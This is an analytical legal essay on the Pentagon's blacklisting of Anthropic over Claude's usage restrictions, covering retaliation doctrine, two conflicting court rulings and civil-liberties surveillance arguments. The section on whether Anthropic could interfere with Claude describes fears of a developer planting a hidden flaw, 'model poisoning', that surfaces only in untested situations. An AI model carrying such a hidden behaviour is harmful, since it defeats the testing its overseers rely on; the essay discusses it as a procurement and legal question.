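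*Hartman v. Moore* (2006) involved William Moore, the chief executive of a company whose machines could read several lines of an address. The Postal Service preferred machines that read one line and a longer postal code. Moore annoyed the agency by criticising it and lobbying Congress. It eventually accepted his argument about the technology but gave the contract to a competitor. Postal inspectors investigated Moore and his company, and a prosecutor charged them with crimes. After a six-week trial, the judge acquitted them for lack of evidence.

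Moore sued the inspectors for retaliation. The Supreme Court held that someone in his position must prove that the charges lacked probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis. Because the prosecutor, rather than the inspectors, had decided to charge him, Moore needed stronger evidence that the inspectors' motive had caused his injury. Retaliation must be the "but-for" cause, meaning the action would not have happened without it, so a bad motive alone is not enough.

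The probable-cause rule covers criminal prosecutions, and the Supreme Court later extended it to most arrests. It doesn't apply to cancelled contracts or to every civil investigation. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from demanding a watchdog group's records after the group reported that ads on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. He had relied on his state's consumer protection law, as Missouri's attorney general did in his letters about chatbots. An AI company that has broken a safety promise would have a harder case, because the investigator could argue that any company with that record would have been subpoenaed.

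### When the critic is also a contractor

A government employer needs some control over what its staff say in order to function. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised the board's attempts to raise money and its spending on athletics. Some of his figures were wrong.

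The Supreme Court weighed Pickering's interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the school board's interest in running its schools efficiently. It ruled for Pickering because his letter hadn't interfered with his teaching or the running of the schools, and nobody had shown that he made false statements knowingly or recklessly. Public employees who complain only about a private grievance, such as their own working hours, usually get no protection under this test.

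In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the *Pickering* balance applies to government contractors as well as employees, though judges should adjust it for the differences between them. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish under contract for a Kansas county. For years he had attacked the county's board in letters to newspapers and at its meetings, and the board ended his contract. A contractor usually works at a greater distance from the government than an employee does and may have other customers, so the government may find a contractor's criticism easier to tolerate.

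The Supreme Court expressly limited *Umbehr* to people who already had a commercial relationship with the government, and it has not decided whether a company bidding for its first contract can sue over retaliation. The Ninth Circuit has applied the same principles to a refusal to award contracts. This matters to AI suppliers because a government that replaces its models every year or two can punish a critic by leaving it out of the next competition.

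The *Pickering* test applies only when the government acts as a customer. In California, the government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contract. An agency that wants a judge to apply the test should therefore take only steps that a dissatisfied customer could take.

In a case involving AI, the government's most persuasive interests would be confidentiality, reliability and the ability to work with the supplier's staff. A chief executive who revealed how a classified system worked would probably lose, even if the information mattered to the public. A chief executive who argued that no current model should choose military targets would have a much stronger case, because such a general warning does not disrupt any operation.

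### Conditions on public money

Officials can also make their demands in advance, as a condition of a grant or contract. The Supreme Court allows this when the condition defines the work that the government is paying for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court voted five to four to uphold regulations that barred clinics from using federal family planning grants for abortion counselling or referrals. It reasoned that government may fund one activity and not another. The clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme that they paid for with other money.

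In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a condition Congress had placed on money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Groups receiving the money had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with prostitutes and feared that such a policy would make that work harder. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that a group could not adopt a belief to get a grant and then contradict it on its own time and with its own money, so the condition controlled its speech outside the programme as well as within it.

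Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that Congress was only choosing suitable partners. He thought a government that wants to discourage prostitution may reasonably prefer to work with people who oppose it. By the same reasoning, an official could prefer an AI supplier that shares the department's view of war.

A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" resembles the condition in *Rust* because it concerns what the government may do with a product it has paid for. The supplier can keep its usage restrictions for other customers and keep arguing for them. A term requiring the supplier to drop those restrictions for all customers, or to declare them mistaken, would resemble the condition in *Alliance for Open Society*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation cites that 2013 decision to argue that the Pentagon imposed conditions outside the relevant contract. That argument is strongest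 against the secondary boycott, which extended to Anthropic's private business.

The order on "woke AI" is closer to the boundary. *Rust* is a good precedent for the order if a developer can keep the government's version of its model separate from the one it offers everyone else, as the clinics could with their government-funded work. If the developer has to retrain its only model, the condition also changes what it offers outside the contract.

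### Are contract terms and models speech?

All these tests cover only speech or other protected activity, so a court has to decide which of the company's actions are protected. An AI company that resists a demand may explain its reasons, refuse to sign, publish a usage policy, and train a model to behave in a certain way. The constitutional arguments for protecting some of these actions are stronger than for others.

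A company's explanation of its negotiating position has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. The government argued in California that nothing connected with a contract negotiation could be protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated pay bargaining with public-sector unions as a matter of great public concern.

It is more doubtful that a company's refusal to accept the government's terms is itself speech. The law professor Michael Dorf gives an example in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026). A company sells the National Park Service traps for relocating wolves and coyotes unharmed. The agency asks to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects the agency plans to kill the animals. If the government then punishes the company, Dorf argues,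 it is retaliating for a refusal to take part in something the company thinks is wrong. People usually have opinions about what they refuse to do, and often voice them, but that doesn't make the refusal speech.

Precedent mostly supports the view that refusing to deal with someone is not expressive in itself. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools had kept military recruiters away to protest the ban on openly gay service members. The Supreme Court reasoned that this conduct was not inherently expressive because nobody would have understood the protest unless the schools explained it. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law that made state contractors promise not to boycott Israel, reasoning that decisions about whom to buy from are commercial. But the Supreme Court had protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), so the question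 is not entirely settled.

An AI company's usage policy can contain both opinions and terms of sale. A statement that AI is too unreliable to direct weapons is an opinion, while a clause that forbids customers to use the model that way is a term of sale. A government agency may reject the clause as a buyer, but that does not give it the right to punish the company for the opinion. A single paragraph may contain both the opinion and the term, so both sides in a lawsuit can quote it to support their case.

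The boldest argument is that a model is itself expression. In their brief, FIRE and its allies say that people at Anthropic chose Claude's training data and the principles it follows, much as editors choose what to publish. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices when they select and arrange posts. On this view, the government cannot make a developer remove a safeguard, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. The Cato Institute, which joined the brief, also compares Claude's answers to media that human editors have curated.

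EFF, which also signed the brief, concludes that making a company rewrite its code to remove guardrails compels the company to express something different. It draws on its 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software, in which courts accepted that computer code can communicate ideas and know-how.

The comparison with encryption has limits. Courts protected source code in large part because programmers write it partly for other programmers to read. Nobody reads the billions of numbers inside a model for the ideas in them. Courts have also allowed governments to regulate what software does even when the code counts as speech. Claude's answer to a question about surveillance looks a lot like expression, but picking out a target and launching a missile is not expression. FIRE's brief uses almost exactly that missile example, though it supports the other side's argument better than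 FIRE's.

Judges have also been cautious about whether algorithmic output is protected speech. The majority in *Moody* left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She questioned why words strung together by a language model should count.

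The phrase "rewrite its code" also describes the dispute poorly, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change a contract, not Claude. The argument would fit better if an agency insisted on a model with more "patriotic" values, or if the GSA had kept its draft clause forbidding models to refuse requests because of the vendor's policies.

Dorf suggests that a developer in such a case might also rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. The developer might argue that a custom model built to government order is similar. Dorf takes no position on whether this argument would succeed. One difference is that Colorado's law gave the designer no lawful way to refuse, whereas a supplier can usually turn down a sale.

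A company that wants constitutional protection therefore has good reason to explain its decisions publicly. If it turns down a contract term without saying why, officials can punish it for what looks like a business decision. Objecting in public gives it protected speech to rely on, although it may also make the officials angrier. Dorf thinks Anthropic could win on evidence that officials were retaliating for what it had said, even though he doesn't regard the refusal itself as speech.

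### An agency drops its critic

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI model to summarise disability claims. On Monday the supplier's chief executive tells a newspaper that the agency's plan to let the model reject claims without human review is reckless. On Friday the agency ends the contract without giving a reason. The contract allows either side to leave at any time.

The supplier's obvious claim is retaliation. It cannot rely on *Bantam Books* or *Vullo*, because the agency acted directly instead of pressuring an intermediary. The executive spoke about how a public body treats disabled people, which is plainly a matter of public concern. *Umbehr* applies because the supplier had an existing contract, and losing a major customer would deter most companies from speaking. The agency's right to end the contract at any time is no defence, because it may not use that right to punish criticism.

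The agency ended the contract four days after the interview, which is good evidence of motive. It would then have to show that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that the interview had damaged its work enough to outweigh the executive's interest in speaking. With no reason on record, the agency would probably lose, though small changes to the facts could reverse that.

| Change to the facts | Effect on the supplier's case |
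|---|---|
| A month before the interview, staff had recommended switching to a cheaper model | Much weaker, because the agency can probably show that it would have left anyway |
| On Tuesday the agency's head wrote, "Find me a reason to drop them" | Much stronger, because the official reason will look like a pretext |
| The executive complained only that the agency paid its bills late | Probably fails, because this is a private commercial grievance |
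| The executive disclosed claimants' medical details | Weaker, because the agency has a strong interest in confidentiality |
| The contract had ended and the supplier was bidding for a new one | Uncertain, because *Umbehr* left bidders out |
| The agency offered to keep the contract if the executive withdrew the criticism | Stronger, because the condition controls speech outside the contract |
| The agency told its other contractors to stop using the supplier's products | Stronger, because this goes beyond a customer's choice and resembles Vullo's pressure on insurers |

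The case is hardest if, the week before the interview, the executive had also refused to let the agency use the model for automatic rejections. The agency then has a legitimate reason to leave, since the product no longer does what it wants. The supplier has to show that the agency would have stayed if not for the interview. It could point out that the agency kept negotiating calmly after the refusal and acted only after the newspaper published the interview. The agency could reply that it had been waiting for a final answer and got one in the interview. The same emails might support either account, and judges who agree on every legal test could still disagree about which account to believe.

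## Why did two courts disagree about Anthropic?

Judge Lin in California and the D.C. Circuit majority read largely the same emails, posts and memorandum but disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. They also disagreed about deference and fair procedure. They were reviewing different measures under different statutes, though their interpretations of those statutes are compatible.

### From the March injunction to the September decision

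On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's secondary boycott and the Section 3252 designation. She delayed her order for a week to give the government time to appeal, and the Justice Department gave notice on 2 April that it would, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The department did not ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

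On 8 April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 designation while its case there continued. In a passage quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They were deciding mainly who would suffer more from waiting, and they put the case on a fast schedule. The panel included Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic.

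Both sides in California agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare. Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both, while George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

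### What the Pentagon's memorandum claimed

The main evidence for the designations is Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and described a risk of "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also argued that Anthropic's usage restrictions gave the company "an operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

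Michael also relied on the Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports more detail from the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

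Lin had doubts about the memorandum's author as well as its contents. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the memorandum was written by Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but nobody had amended the regulation. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

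### Did officials punish the speech or the refusal?

Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the company had become more dangerous partly because it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

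Lin also relied on the sequence of events. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for two years, and no official recorded any doubt about the company's trustworthiness until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth then acted the day after Amodei published his refusal, and they announced the penalties on social media before anyone had started the formal process. Lin saw little explanation for this other than an attempt to make an example of a critic.

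The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and it pointed to the continuing talks as evidence. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw both polite contract talks by email, which might have succeeded, and a public punishment for public criticism. On that view, officials could have wanted to reach a deal with Anthropic and also make an example of it.

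Katsas began his account earlier. Anthropic has called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon never penalised it in 2024 or 2025 and instead sought more business with it. The talks continued after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after Amodei finally rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas therefore found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion.

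He gave the insults little weight, writing in passages reprinted by Reason that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. In any case, he read Hegseth's post as a complaint about the contract. Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for full access to the company's models.

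Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic would have escaped punishment if it had signed. The legal question, however, is whether officials would also have punished a company that refused the same term but said nothing in public. If they blacklisted Anthropic only because it both refused and criticised them, its speech was still a cause of the punishment. Anthropic's years of advocacy without penalty do not rule this out, because it had not yet refused the Pentagon's term. General advocacy for AI safety is also less provocative than a public argument with the Pentagon during a negotiation.

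No other company is known to have refused quietly, so Anthropic cannot be compared with one that did. The next best evidence is Michael's memorandum, which counts Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons a contract dispute had become a security threat. It is hard to be confident that Michael would have reached the same conclusion without that hostility. In the passages Reason reprints, Katsas answers the argument about Hegseth's post but does not address Michael's complaints about the press.

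Some of Lin's inferences are weak too. Hegseth had set the deadline and threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, so the fact that the penalties came a day after it is weak evidence that the statement prompted them. Lin took "strong-arm", a word in both posts, to mean public pressure. But Trump accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon into obeying its "Terms of Service", which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. The two years of tolerance are also weaker evidence than she suggested, because in January 2026 Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract.

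Lin's least convincing step relied on a government brief, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin treated this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by signing. But Hegseth's ultimatum implied that signing would avoid them, and a lawyer's description of a risk, written months later, is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done.

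The judges also reviewed different measures. Lin considered Trump's order, the secondary boycott and the Section 3252 designation together, as the government agreed she should. A disagreement about military uses of Claude does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a defence supplier could not buy it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, and a contractual motive explains that exclusion much better.

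The burden of proof also mattered. In California it shifted to the government once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, but in Washington it stayed with Anthropic because the majority found that the company had not shown any causal link.

Lin's finding of retaliation is well supported for the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted. The evidence is closer for the Section 4713 exclusion. If the Pentagon wanted no usage restrictions in its systems, it had a reason to exclude even a company that quietly refused to lift them, but Michael's own account leaves real doubt about whether it would have.

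### Two definitions of "supply chain risk"

Congress wrote the two statutes eight years apart and defined the risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
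| The effect | To spy on the system, or to deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | To deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is doing neither. The Senate committee behind the 2010 law had worried about suppliers putting "counterfeit or malicious code" into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin could not see how a frank refusal and one executive's question gave the government reason to fear sabotage. If officials could apply the label to any supplier they found arrogant or hard to trust, she wrote, the limits Congress had set would mean nothing.

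The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under Section 3252, but it considered Section 4713 broader. The majority relied on ordinary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

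Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read it as covering similar "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

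Because Henderson concluded that the Pentagon had no statutory power to exclude Anthropic, she did not need to decide why it had done so. Her dissent therefore does not support Lin's finding of retaliation. In Washington, only Katsas and Rao ruled on the speech claim, and both rejected it.

The statute's wording partly supports the majority. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" instead of the "an adversary" it had used in 2010, and it put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. A supplier can also extract data without meaning harm. But the majority's reading covers almost the whole software industry, since every developer decides how its product works and no licence allows everything. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described quite different threats.

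A broad definition would matter less if the Pentagon had to choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The majority considered whether a less intrusive option was available, but decided that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude. After that ruling, it is hard to say what would stop the Pentagon from designating any supplier whose terms it found unacceptable. Henderson's reading at least leaves the statute a purpose distinct from ordinary purchasing decisions.

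### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in its contracts, so the majority needed to connect the company's views to how the product worked. The government's account of this connection changed during the litigation. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers in California were saying that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might build a hidden flaw into a model before delivering it.

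Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) covered the D.C. Circuit hearing in May and still described the Pentagon's case as a fear that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time". Two Anthropic executives gave sworn evidence in California that it could not. Anthropic also cannot send out an update as the maker of ordinary software would, but has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. The Pentagon had also begun checking its existing Anthropic products for malicious changes, but the government did not claim to have found any.

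Lin concluded that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority was right that an army cannot keep using an old model while its enemies get better ones. The Pentagon also has a fair point about testing. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials cannot evaluate them as they would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer could in principle hide a behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tested.

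But every developer could do that. Anthropic differed because its leaders had said openly which uses they opposed. Those statements give the Pentagon a reason to doubt the company's cooperation, but testers can also use them to decide where to look, which they couldn't do with a supplier that kept its objections private.

The government also had a milder way to deal with the same worry. In June, a presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Such a rule applies to every supplier and does not require officials to call any of them an enemy. It would not stop a determined saboteur, but the government never identified any reason to think Anthropic was one.

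### How far the judges deferred to the Pentagon

Both courts accepted that judges should respect the government's expertise on national security. The D.C. Circuit majority called for "more deference" to national security assessments. It concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

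Lin was more willing to ask whether officials believed their own explanation. She relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census and held that agencies must give genuine reasons for important decisions. The government cited a later case in which the justices let an agency reconsider a policy its leaders already wanted to end. That agency had taken six weeks, while Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

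Lin also found that a real fear of sabotage was inconsistent with the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, the email about a deal, and the later talks on Mythos. She would have ruled for Anthropic even under the *Pickering* test, which gives the government more freedom when it acts as a customer, because the penalties went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of tampering could justify.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps some control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief on the D.C. Circuit's docket that supported the Pentagon. His argument justifies replacing Anthropic, which Lin expressly allowed, but it is a much weaker justification for a boycott or a ban at agencies that don't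 fight wars.

The Pentagon has a stronger argument about subcontractors. It can stop buying Claude directly, but a contractor may have built Claude into something else the military uses. Lin replied that Michael never raised this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf products, and Claude is widely available commercially, so the rule might leave the gap the Pentagon was worried about. The D.C. Circuit majority had better reason than Lin acknowledged to think that an exclusion had to cover subcontractors.

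Judges are poorly placed to predict whether a supplier will be reliable in a war, and they should usually leave that to the Pentagon. But courts routinely decide whether a stated reason is the real one, as they do in employment and discrimination cases. The majority's deference on the danger posed by Claude is therefore easier to defend than its brief treatment of the officials' motives.

### Notice and a chance to reply

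Congress generally requires the government to warn a company before excluding it under Section 4713 and to let it respond. Hegseth skipped this step, citing urgency. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials only on 19 March, ten days after the company had sued. Anthropic then asked Hegseth to reconsider, and on 3 June he refused. The company complained that the government should have told it about the refusal sooner, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

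The D.C. Circuit majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had already "mounted a failed challenge", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. The clause requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain rights, but the majority accepted that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards.

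Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the measures in her case. A company can bring a due process claim if officials damage its reputation and also take away something it has a legal right to. The government had labeled Anthropic a danger to the country and ended its right to compete for federal work. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her March injunction. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they took effect.

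She found no urgency that excused the lack of warning. If Anthropic had seen Michael's memorandum in advance, it could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, a "Chinese military company". The court held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before it applies such a label, unless it shows a particular need for speed.

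Section 3252 lets the defense secretary act without notifying the company in advance, but he must decide in writing that nothing less intrusive would work and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth discussed no alternatives in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. The government argued that the omission did not matter because of his "commitment to his course of action". Lin answered that Hegseth might still have changed his mind if he had been better informed.

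The majority's view of harmless error is hard to accept. Hegseth declined to reverse his decision three months after telling the public it was final, which is weak evidence of how he would have responded before committing himself. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

### What the rulings leave in force

| Measure | Outcome in court | Effect |
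|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin found it unlawful | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's secondary boycott | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and Lin set it aside | Contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin set it aside | It no longer bars Anthropic from national security systems |
| Section 4713 designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |

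The California victory changes little for Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon, because the surviving designation covers the same ground and more. It matters much more to civilian agencies and to contractors' other customers. Lin's order still lets any agency stop using Claude for a lawful reason. She also refused to delay the order by seven days, because the government had obeyed the March injunction for five months without pointing to any harm.

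The government won on some claims in California. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked authority to issue the order. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one claim about their powers, because they had taken only interim steps. The Treasury, the State Department and others, by contrast, had made final decisions to drop Anthropic.

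### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court (en banc). Its main objection, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and that the panel overlooked plain evidence of retaliation and contradicted earlier rulings. It warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

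A week later, several outside groups filed in support of the petition. The supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary under President Barack Obama, and other former national security officials. A group of Catholic theologians argued that Anthropic's position was consistent with church teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

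Full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The *Hesai* decision may help Anthropic on the question of notice, and Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a way to rule for the company without deciding what motivated Hegseth. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and news reports up to early December mention no decision.

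In the Ninth Circuit, the two sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did on 25 September. Lin's final ruling has since superseded that injunction, and the government would have to appeal against the final ruling to undo her finding of retaliation. If the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding and the D.C. Circuit left its own decision alone, two appeals courts would have attributed opposite motives to the same officials over the same few days. That conflict would make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case.

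## What do civil-liberties groups fear, and what do their critics answer?

Much of the argument outside the courtroom is about whether Anthropic's limits on Claude were good policy, which neither court had to decide. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, backed the company because they think that AI makes it practical to watch whole populations and that US privacy law would do little to prevent it. Other groups worry more about public debate. Critics of these groups answer that a private company should not decide how the government defends the country, however good its intentions.

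### How scattered records become a profile

The two groups make the surveillance argument in a brief sent to the D.C. Circuit with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Phones, apps and websites produce records of where people go and what they read. Data brokers collect these records, combine them with credit files and public records, and sell the result, often to government agencies. One broker, X-Mode, paid developers to put its code in apps, including a weather app and Muslim prayer apps, and sold the location data to US military customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from US phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.

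Such data often comes without names. But a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, and an analyst can look for that person in property records and a staff directory. The analyst can then add other records, such as social media posts, licence plates, and the web-browsing data that five parts of the Pentagon have bought. The combined file may reveal that someone attends a mosque or sees a psychiatrist, even if no single record shows this.

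Agencies could do all of this without AI, but it used to take dozens of analysts weeks or months, so they had to choose whom to investigate. A language model can read phone trails, browsing logs and posts in their different formats for everyone in a database. An official could build a file on every person first and then search the files for suspects. The shortage of analysts protected people's privacy without any law requiring it, and AI removes that protection.

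FIRE and its allies also warn that the Pentagon could use a language model and public information to identify the people behind anonymous accounts on a mass scale.

Some agencies already use AI in similar ways. According to the ACLU and CDT, Customs and Border Protection uses AI to analyse drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop, and the State Department uses it to search online posts for alleged terrorist sympathies. The groups also count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on mistaken face recognition matches.

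None of these examples involves the Pentagon or Claude, and the groups admit that the public knows relatively little about how the government uses AI tools. They make a convincing case that the Pentagon could profile Americans in this way, but they have no direct evidence that it planned to do so with Claude.

### Why "lawful" protects less than it seems to

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. If he is right about the law, a contract that allows only lawful uses already rules out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

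The ACLU and CDT reply that the law has large gaps. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before it obtains certain records from communications companies, but the act does not cover data brokers. It is also unclear how far the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches extends. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant for seven days of a phone's location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision "narrow" and says it does not address data the agency buys, so in its view an agency can buy information that it would otherwise need a judge's permission to get.

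Internal rules add little protection. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything the public can buy, if they reasonably believe a department function requires it.

Officials have also interpreted legal limits loosely. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every domestic phone call under a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, reasoning that some might become useful one day. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Congress ended the programme two years later.

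People who suspect an agency has exceeded its legal authority can rarely challenge it in court. The government seldom tells them it has watched them, and the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not show that it would intercept their conversations. Even when plaintiffs have public evidence, the government may ask the judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. In practice, a contract for "all lawful uses" allows whatever the government's lawyers think is lawful, and their advice is often secret.

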